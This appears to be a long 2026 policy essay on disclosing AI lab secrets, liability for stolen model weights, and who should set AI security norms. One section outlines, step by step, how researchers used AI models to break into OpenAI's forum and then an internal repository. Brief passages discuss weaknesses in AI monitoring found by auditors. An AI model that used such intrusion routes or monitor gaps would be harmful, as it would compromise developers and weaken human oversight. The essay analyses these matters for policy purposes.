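Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing some of it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, according to ETV Bharat's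 *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The researchers denied being the source of a news article about the security of OpenAI's latest model and warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Outside safety organisations aren't on California's list of recipients either, so an employee who gave one evidence of a real danger might have no protection. Excluding them makes some sense, since a small non-profit may be easier to hack than the developer. But an employee could reasonably doubt that an attorney general's office would understand a safety test. California could add a few evaluators that already have secure arrangements with developers, which would give employees an expert to talk to without letting them choose any recipient they liked.

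People can give some warnings without disclosing confidential files. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports on 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on the company's safety culture. One complaint, recounted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was that no colleague Robinson knew of had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could answer this criticism in public, and a thief could learn almost nothing from it.

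### Security researchers and the OpenAI repository

Security researchers mostly follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, agrees on a deadline, and publishes the details after the fix or when the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero research team gives companies 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

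In September 2026 the public learned that three researchers at a start-up called Hacktron AI had privately reported a security problem to OpenAI, then gone on to reach one of the company's internal code repositories. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the repository held the company's "algorithmic secrets". Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, describes how they got in:

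1. OpenAI's user forum ran on Discourse, a free program that relied on an image-processing tool called libheif. The tool had a flaw that let a malicious image run an attacker's code. Its developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix.
2. On 23 June the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack. It worked on their own copy of Discourse but not on OpenAI's forum, which placed data at random locations in memory so that attackers couldn't predict where to find it.
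3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way around this defence.
4. Once inside the forum, the researchers found a mistake in the login system that OpenAI's employees also used for sensitive internal tools. They told OpenAI about three hours after breaking into the forum.
5. They then took over an employee's account to see how far the problem went, and reached the repository.

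OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of the report. The story became public 86 days after the report, just within the usual 90-day disclosure window. This was a good outcome for OpenAI because anyone else with access to Opus 5 could have tried the same attack without reporting it.

The fifth step is harder to defend because OpenAI already knew about the problem by then. A company might treat a flaw in a user forum as minor, and proving that it led to secret code did make the urgency obvious. But the researchers could have asked OpenAI to check the rest of the route or provide a test account instead of using a real employee's.

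A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Researchers want one because US law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even with good intentions. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and one company's promise doesn't bind another whose software or data the researcher also accessed.

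A useful safe harbour would specify exactly where researchers must stop. They could copy only what they needed to prove that they had access, and they would have to ask the company before going further. The company would have to answer within hours, because a longer wait would give researchers a reason to continue without permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, but only when the work follows established practices, so that the protection doesn't excuse carelessness.

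The same protection should cover someone who finds a flaw while reading leaked code, provided they report it and don't republish the code. Criminals will read the leak whatever the rules are, and the developer is better off if honest researchers read it too.

Ninety days also looks too long when a fix already exists. Anyone could have studied the public fix to libheif and looked for websites that hadn't installed it. A deadline of a week or two would be more sensible in such cases. Flaws in a model's safeguards may need more time, because the developer might have to retrain the model. If the same trick works on several companies' models, the researcher should tell all of them before publishing.

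### Journalists and the hydrogen bomb

US law gives journalists a lot of freedom to publish material that someone else obtained illegally. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call. The call concerned a matter of public interest, and the host had played no part in intercepting it. A reporter who obtains leaked safety documents is in a similar position, as long as the reporter didn't break into a server to get them.

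Courts are especially reluctant to impose a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has to meet a very heavy burden to get such an order, even if it could later prosecute someone for the same publication.

*United States v. Progressive* is the closest thing to a precedent for dangerous technical information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained secret data under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers weapon designs wherever they come from. In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted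 that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

The order lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the case is a fairly weak precedent.

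Warren's reasoning would apply quite well to stolen weights, because the main harm from a leak is that it saves other people time. Weights could save them more time than Morland's article did, because a reader of the article would still have needed uranium, factories and years of engineering, while someone with the weights would mostly need rented chips.

However, the order against *The Progressive* rested on a law that specifically allowed it, and Congress has passed no equivalent for model weights. A court might use trade secret law to block publication if the weights hadn't yet spread, as California's Supreme Court accepted in principle in the DeCSS case. Another case about the same program suggests that weights would get less protection than an article. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS or linking to it. The court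 agreed that code is speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. That argument seems even stronger for weights, since hardly anyone would download them to read.

An order against posting weights therefore seems justifiable if it is narrow enough not to restrict reporting. A newspaper could still describe what leaked, quote internal emails and explain how the company failed to protect the file. The order might not achieve much, since a single copy elsewhere could defeat it, as Hansen's letter defeated an earlier order in 1979. But it would at least keep a well-known website from making the download easy.

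Disclosures about safety tooling are harder to judge. Suppose a reporter receives documents showing that a developer's filter misses half of all requests about a certain toxin. Readers have a strong interest in knowing the failure rate, but not the wordings that get through. The reporter could give the company a day or two to repair the filter, then publish the rate without the wordings. If the documents contain passwords, the reporter should warn the company at once.

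### Auditors who see what the public can't

Outside auditors can check a company's safety claims against evidence that the company has good reason to keep secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by reading the internal version, which included examples withheld from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

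Someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Publishing the withheld examples may still have been dangerous, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could learn from them what the monitors miss. An auditor can report that the evidence is worse than it looks without revealing those details.

Anthropic did not use its power to veto this review or remove parts of it, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. But a company with a veto might use it when the criticism is worse. In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto for its closest evaluators. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow categories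 of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

A review in November, which began before these terms, was a harder test of redaction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year or so earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Yet according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow progress.

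Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The roadmap concern is a good reason to redact details if they really would speed up competitors. But almost anything inside a company could be called commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

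METR partly deals with this by stating whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. When the missing evidence is important, a second auditor should read it and say whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

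### Does every auditor add a new route for leaks?

Each additional reader could lose a document, sell it or fall for a hacker's trick. Six evaluators working on company laptops probably add about as much risk as six new employees with the same access, which is a small increase for a large company. The risk grows if they take documents away. METR's report on February and March covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so if all the evidence behind it were stored in one place, an intruder could learn about four developers from one break-in.

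Auditors' findings can be as sensitive as the documents they read. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of these vulnerabilities would have been very useful to a thief before Anthropic fixed them.

It is safest to keep audit evidence on the developer's machines and let auditors take away only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though auditors would need a way to check the summaries.

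Under this arrangement, the company controls the evidence and could later change a document that embarrassed it. The auditor could guard against this by keeping a hash of each file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the contents. Anthropic could then hold the only copy of its monitoring records but could not change them unnoticed.

### A test for sorting disclosures

Whether a disclosure deserves protection should depend on what it reveals, who receives it, and whether a narrower disclosure would have served the same purpose. A person's job title is a poor substitute for this test, because an employee can sell secrets and an anonymous stranger can report a serious flaw. The table applies the test to typical cases.

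| Disclosure | Would something narrower have worked? | Protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gives an attorney general test results that contradict the company's public claims | Probably not | Yes |
| An employee posts the weights to prove that a model is dangerous | Yes, describing the test to an official | No |
| A researcher reports a flaw privately with proof of access | No | Yes |
| A researcher keeps exploring after the company knows about the flaw | Usually, by asking for permission first | Only if the company agreed or didn't respond |
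| A newspaper reports that a filter often fails | No | Yes |
| A newspaper prints the wordings that defeat the filter | Yes, the failure rate | Not before the developer has had time to fix it |
| An auditor publishes conclusions but withholds the dangerous details | No | Yes |

The existence of a narrower option should count against an employee only if that option had a realistic chance of working. If an employee reported a danger to managers and then to a regulator, and both ignored it, giving a newspaper a summary may be the narrowest disclosure left. The rules should also allow for some mistakes. An employee who sends a regulator 50 pages when ten would have been enough shouldn't lose protection for disclosing the ten necessary pages.

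It's hard to think of a case where publishing a model's weights should be protected. Even if a company were hiding a catastrophic danger, giving everyone the model would make that danger worse.

The test can't yet settle the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, because the public doesn't know what they shared or who received it. It would be easy to defend giving a short description of a safety problem to an evaluator who already worked with the company under a confidentiality agreement, but not sending detailed training methods to a personal email account. OpenAI and the researchers could let an independent investigator review the material confidentially and publish a finding, so that other employees would know which disclosures are acceptable without the material being disclosed again.

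## How should responsibility and losses be shared after a leak?

Someone who steals a model and uses it to hurt people should pay for the damage, but thieves are often abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. When that happens, others have to share the loss. The developer should probably carry the largest share in most cases, because it controls who can access the weights. Its share should be smaller when no reasonable precaution would have stopped the thief.

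### Four grounds for responsibility

A party can be responsible because it caused the leak, could have prevented it most easily, can still limit the harm, or profited from the system. Different parties often meet these criteria. Anthropic caused the Claude Code leak and earned the revenue from the product, but the npm registry could have easily prevented the leak by holding the package for confirmation, and GitHub could do the most to limit the copying. If a contractor loses a password and a thief uses it to copy a model, the contractor caused the leak, but the developer could have prevented it by never giving the contractor access to the file, and a cloud provider may be the only company able to switch off the attacker's machines.

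It seems best for losses to fall on whoever could have prevented the leak most cheaply, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to take the precaution. The US agency NTIA considers a similar principle in *Liability Rules and Standards*, asking whether some parties should bear more responsibility because they are better able to identify and reduce risks.

The ability to limit harm justifies a duty to act, but it would be unfair to make a cloud provider pay for losses just because it can shut a model down. It should pay if it ignored a credible warning. When nobody was careless, profit matters most in deciding who pays, because someone still has to bear the loss and a company that earns billions from a model can absorb it more easily than an injured patient can.

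Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice: a system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and care after deployment (The Brighter Side of News, *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*). A theft splits these layers between the developer, who chose the objective and the training, and the thief, who chooses the deployment and gives the instructions. The developer can no longer repair the stolen copy, but it can still warn people about it.

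### How does negligence law treat a stolen model?

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Each of these can be hard to prove after a theft.

Judge Learned Hand set out a test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Roughly, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm expected without it. Suppose a cap on outgoing data costs a developer $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $800 million, the cap prevents an expected $20 million of harm a year, so skipping it is negligent.

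But the cap costs more than the $4 million it saves the developer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Trump America AI Act Is a Disaster* argues that frontier companies already have a commercial incentive to protect their weights, but concedes that they sometimes fall short. That incentive does not include the $800 million.

A developer can't excuse weak security just by showing that its rivals were no more secure. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. A court could similarly treat RAND's security levels as evidence of what a careful company would do.

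The thief's crime makes the case harder because courts traditionally held that a stranger's deliberate crime broke the link between one party's carelessness and the harm. Courts now often make an exception when the crime is exactly what reasonable care should have prevented. California drivers who leave their keys in the car usually don't have to pay for a thief's crash. But in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the state's Supreme Court held that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer could be liable after joyriders started it and couldn't stop it. A model that is unusually good at hacking seems more like the bulldozer than the car.

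Developers sued after a leak could cite a 1998 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the manufacturers of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing. The court reasoned partly that such bombs were rare and hard to make, so the manufacturers couldn't have foreseen the attack. Frontier developers would struggle to make that argument, because they publish reports on the danger of theft and on their models' hacking abilities.

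The victim also has to show that the stolen model made a difference. An attack may leave no clear sign of which model the attacker used. If an open-weight model could have done the same thing, the theft may have changed nothing. Open models catch up within months, so a lawsuit over an attack a year after the theft would be much weaker.

Even people with a strong case might not recover most of their losses. US courts often refuse to make a careless company pay strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. After an AI leak, an injured patient could sue the developer, but a hospital might not recover its lost income.

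### Alternatives to negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, and it can cover harm caused by thieves. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storehouse near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the storehouse were strictly liable for the damage.

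The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that would have states treat frontier AI the same way. Developers that have trained a model with more than about 10^26 operations would pay for "catastrophic harm", which means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. It doesn't mention theft, but this probably includes harm a thief causes with the model.

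The main attraction of strict liability is that victims wouldn't have to find out what went wrong inside a secretive company. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI also argues that developers should be asking what would make their systems safe, not what they must do to avoid losing in court. In response to fears about innovation, it argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good reply if developers also collect most of the benefits, but much of the value of AI goes to customers and the public, so strict liability could discourage some worthwhile models.

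Regulators can instead fine a company for poor security before anyone steals anything, and they don't need to link an attack to a model. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to maintain a "robust security programme", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Broadband Breakfast reports that penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, fines normally go to the government, so victims still need another source of money.

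Compulsory insurance helps ensure that there is money to cover losses. The US has required it for nuclear power since 1957. The owner of each large reactor now buys about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the owners contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each of them a reason to care about the others' security. But insurers would struggle to set fair prices without a record of past thefts. The expected cost of a $1 billion loss is $10 million a year if its annual chance is 1%, but $50 million if it is 5%.

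A safe harbour protects a company that meets a standard from some claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation rejected "blanket safe harbors". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that this position leaves open the standard of care, who can sue, and whether following the rules would be a complete defence or only evidence of care.

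Treating compliance as evidence seems better than treating it as a complete defence, because standards for AI security are immature and attackers improve quickly. A complete defence would also depend heavily on whoever certifies the company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that under Illinois's law developers pay their own auditors, and that little except uncertain liability would discourage them from hiring lenient ones. A complete defence would remove that deterrent by shielding certified developers from liability.

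Some proposed legal protections for developers have little to do with security. The RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers in return for openness about training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). A developer could publish excellent documentation and still guard its weights poorly.

### Do current proposals reach stolen models?

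Most current proposals deal with defective products or AI agents that misbehave, so it's often unclear how they would treat theft.

| Text | Who would pay | Does it reach a stolen model? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Unclear |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US bill) | Developers without reasonable safeguards against hacking, and reckless operators | Possibly |
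| CLAIM Act (US draft) | Developers whose agents cause harm | Unclear |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Developers of defective systems, and people who misuse them | The thief would be liable, the developer only doubtfully |
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | Frontier developers, regardless of fault | Probably, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers of defective products, regardless of fault | Probably not |

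The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would set minimum standards that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations, according to the sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is unclear whether this would apply when a thief uses a stolen model in an attack, because the thief intended the attack but the developer did not. The sponsors could settle this by saying whether the rule covers a model that someone else controls.

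The AI Agent Accountability Act may suit cases of theft better. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A court might well count protecting the weights as one of those safeguards. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer could argue that an agent running on a thief's computers is no longer its agent.

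The AI LEAD Act counts anyone who uses or operates a system as a deployer, and anyone who substantially modifies one as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A thief who removed a model's safeguards could be both. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the original developer would be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects "present at the time of deployment". If a thief is the first to deploy an unreleased model, it's unclear whether that counts as the deployment.

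The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so a hospital couldn't recover its own losses. A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would normally protect the developer of a stolen unreleased model. If the model was already on sale as a hosted service, the developer could still argue that it never supplied the thief's copy. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that companies deploying modified models can be liable under the directive, but this doesn't help the victims of an anonymous criminal.

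*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. But the administration's legislative framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. An attack with a stolen model is such a use, so unless Congress made an exception for careless security, that rule could block many of the lawsuits that are supposed to replace regulation.

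### A worked example: an attack on a hospital

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley argues companies should be responsible if a recklessly made AI agent crashes a hospital's emergency room. Suppose that agent runs on a stolen model.

A developer hires a contractor to test a new model that is very good at hacking, and gives the contractor's staff accounts that can copy the weights. On 1 March 2027 a criminal steals one employee's password and copies the weights. A week later the criminal posts them on a model hub. A separate gang downloads them, rents 64 chips from a cloud provider, and on 29 March shuts down a hospital's computers for two weeks. Several patients are injured because their treatment is late. The hospital's losses are $50 million in lost income and repair costs, and the patients' injuries come to $10 million.

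| Party | Before the leak | First days | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let contractors use the model without copying it, cap outgoing data, carry insurance | Cut off access, report the theft, give hubs and cloud providers ways to recognise the model | Use its own copy to find flaws, help pay for fixes, compensate victims |
| Contractor | Require physical security keys, limit and log access | Tell the developer within a day, preserve the logs | Fix the weakness, pay its share |
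| Model hub | Set up a way to block known stolen files | Block exact copies, have people review suspected variants | Rescan uploads, restore files it removed wrongly |
| Cloud provider | Know who its large customers are, staff an emergency contact | Investigate good evidence, suspend the gang's account | Keep records for investigators, watch for the gang's return |
| Government | Set and check minimum security standards | Warn software makers and hospitals | Pursue the thieves, fund emergency fixes |

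The hospital also has a duty to install patches promptly. Suppose it left a published patch uninstalled for two months and the gang got in through the flaw. The developer could cheaply have kept the weights on its own servers, and the contractor didn't require security keys. The hub and the cloud provider acted as soon as they received good evidence, so they pay nothing. The table gives a reasonable division of the $60 million if none of the criminals can pay. The percentages are judgements and don't predict what a court would do.

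| Who bears the loss | Original case | Developer had ignored warnings | Foreign state used advanced methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% ($36 million) | 80% ($48 million) | 25% ($15 million) |
| Contractor | 30% ($18 million) | 10% ($6 million) | 5% ($3 million) |
| Hospital | 10% ($6 million) | 10% ($6 million) | 10% ($6 million) |
| Public fund | 0% | 0% | 60% ($36 million) |

Current law might divide the money differently. Financial losses are difficult to recover, and a court could also assign part of the fault to the criminals. If it assigned them half and everyone else paid only their own share, the victims would be $30 million short. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. This rule suits the example because the developer chose the contractor and could have required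 it to carry insurance.

Contracts can change who ultimately pays. A contractor might promise to reimburse the developer, or the developer might try to pass on nearly all the risk. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can't bind a hospital that never signed them. The ARCH Act would also cancel other companies' promises to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act.

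#### If the developer had ignored warnings

Suppose the developer's security team had written in January that contractors could copy the weights, and managers postponed a cheap fix. The developer should pay a larger share of the losses because it knew about the danger and could have removed it. The contractor should pay less because the fix would have made the stolen password far less useful.

The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center is a useful comparison. A 1985 report for the Port Authority, which owned the building, had warned that terrorists could put a bomb in the public car park. In 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, ruling that the agency was immune because its security decisions were a government function. A private AI developer wouldn't normally have that immunity.

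Any large company will have some security issues it hasn't got to yet, so an unheeded warning should count heavily only if it was specific and credible and the company could have acted on it in time.

#### If the attacker was a foreign state

An intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret instead of posting them on a hub, so the example would no longer include that step. If the service used previously unknown software flaws to get past good defences, the developer should pay much less than in the original case. RAND doubted in 2024 that anyone could stop such an attacker, and a company can't reasonably pay for national defence by itself. The developer should still pay a share because it made a profit and decided to let a contractor's accounts copy the weights.

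Each party's share of the losses should depend more on how the theft was carried out than on the thief's nationality. If the foreign service simply used a stolen password, as the criminal did, the developer and contractor should pay their original shares. Otherwise, a careless company would pay less just because the thief was a government.

Victims would need the public fund because they could rarely sue the foreign state. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that US law didn't allow a Maryland man to sue Ethiopia for allegedly spying on his computer from abroad. Private insurance may not pay either. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers might still cover an attack on one hospital but could reject claims from a campaign against hundreds. The US government has shared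 the cost of large insured terrorism losses since 2002, and Congress could create a similar arrangement for AI theft.

### Does liability discourage prompt reporting?

A company that reports a theft helps victims sue it, so liability creates a reason to stay quiet. Suppose a theft exposes the company to $100 million in claims. If victims would succeed 80% of the time after a report but only 40% of the time without one, staying quiet saves the company an expected $40 million. If the authorities uncover half of all hidden thefts, the penalty for hiding one must exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too low to do that, even where the law requires a report.

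Congress could reduce the incentive by protecting the report without protecting the company from claims over the theft itself. Similarly, under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, plaintiffs can't use a company's report as evidence, but they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. An AI law could adopt this rule and also reduce fines for companies that report on time. It shouldn't reduce compensation, because the patients' injuries cost the same either way.

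Hiding a theft should also make the company liable for harm that a warning could have prevented. In the hospital example, four weeks passed between the theft and the attack. If the developer had known and kept quiet, it should pay the hospital's 10% as well, unless it could show that a warning would have made no difference. A company that can document its precautions has less reason to fear reporting a theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability.

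### Would open-weight developers escape these duties?

A hospital attacked by a gang is no better off if the gang used a model that the developer published on purpose rather than one that was stolen. If the rules apply only after a theft, a developer could avoid them by giving the model away. That would be unfair to companies that try to protect their models, and it could encourage reckless releases.

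Most duties should therefore depend on what a model can do, not on how the attacker got it. Open and closed developers should both test for dangerous abilities, warn software makers about the flaws their models can find, and carry insurance if the possible harm is large. An open-weight developer should also protect the weights until it releases them. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents once its weights are public, so reports about open models would have to come mostly from victims, hubs and cloud providers.

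A developer that publishes a model and one that has a model stolen aren't equally to blame in every case. A company that tests a model carefully before publishing it, and gives defenders time to use it first, may do more good than harm even if a criminal later misuses it. But a developer that knowingly publishes a model that could shut down hospitals seems at least as responsible as one that carelessly let a thief take the same model, and more responsible than one whose model was stolen despite strong security.

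The ARCH Act doesn't quite follow this principle. Its section on open-weight releases covers reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of publication, while its general rule has no time limit. A developer whose closed model was stolen could therefore be liable for an attack six years later, while one that deliberately published the same model might not be. Applying one time limit to both would be fairer. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but probably not a company that publishes a model to attract paying customers.

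Liability will work less well against foreign developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a US hospital might win a judgment against one but never collect. If only American open-weight developers faced heavy liability, some would stop publishing while the Chinese models stayed available. The hospital would then face much the same attackers with nobody it could realistically sue. This is another reason to have a public fund and to help hospitals install patches before an attack.

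## Which institutions should set the norms?

No single institution is well placed to set and enforce rules for protecting advanced AI systems. AI companies understand the systems best, intelligence agencies understand the attackers best, and only legislatures can make the rules binding. Existing rules also focus on model weights and mostly leave out source code and safety tooling.

A good norm-setter needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak defence, and intelligence on who is trying to steal models and how. It should be independent of the companies, quick to change a rule when attackers improve, and able to punish a company that breaks one. It also needs reach across borders, because developers have staff, customers and data centres in many countries. The ratings below are rough judgements.

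| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Intelligence on attackers | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | High | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Industry bodies | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| CAISI and NIST | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| NSA | High | High | High, but it has its own interests | Medium | Informal | Medium |
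| Congress and licensed auditors | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| EU AI Office | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| International bodies | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low | High |

### Companies and industry bodies

Developers can strengthen or weaken their own security policies overnight. Anthropic weakened its standard in May 2025 by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers. Companies may also prefer rules with few security requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules, including state bills, the EU Code of Practice and voluntary commitments. The only one without security measures was a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators, though Anthropic's later draft bill includes them.

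The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a short guide to basic security practices. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Coalition for Secure AI has written more detailed advice on responding to incidents, though its worked playbooks don't cover stolen weights. Both bodies can draw on engineers who do this work every day. But they depend on their members for money and staff, and a member that ignores their advice faces no penalty.

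### What can competitors legally agree?

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually accept technical standards that make products safer, but companies have abused such standards. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt one of the steel companies from antitrust liability.

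Large AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a security standard that only they can afford. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Sharing information about attacks is much safer legally, because a 2015 law protects companies that exchange it from antitrust claims. But in February 2026 Congress extended that law only until the end of September. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would renew it for longer.

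Joint decisions about suppliers are riskier. If several developers had agreed to stop using Mercor after its breach, Mercor could have called the agreement an illegal boycott. A safer approach would be for a public body to publish a security standard for suppliers and for each developer to decide separately whether to require it.

### CAISI, NIST and the NSA

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and drafts voluntary guidance. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Through these evaluations, its staff learn what the models can do, but not necessarily how well the companies guard them. In its 2024 guidance on secure software development for AI, NIST asks developers to protect their code and training data as well as their weights, which makes the guidance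 broader than most.

CAISI can't make anyone follow its advice, and it has to compete with AI companies for staff. The June bill would give it $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than the usual government salaries.

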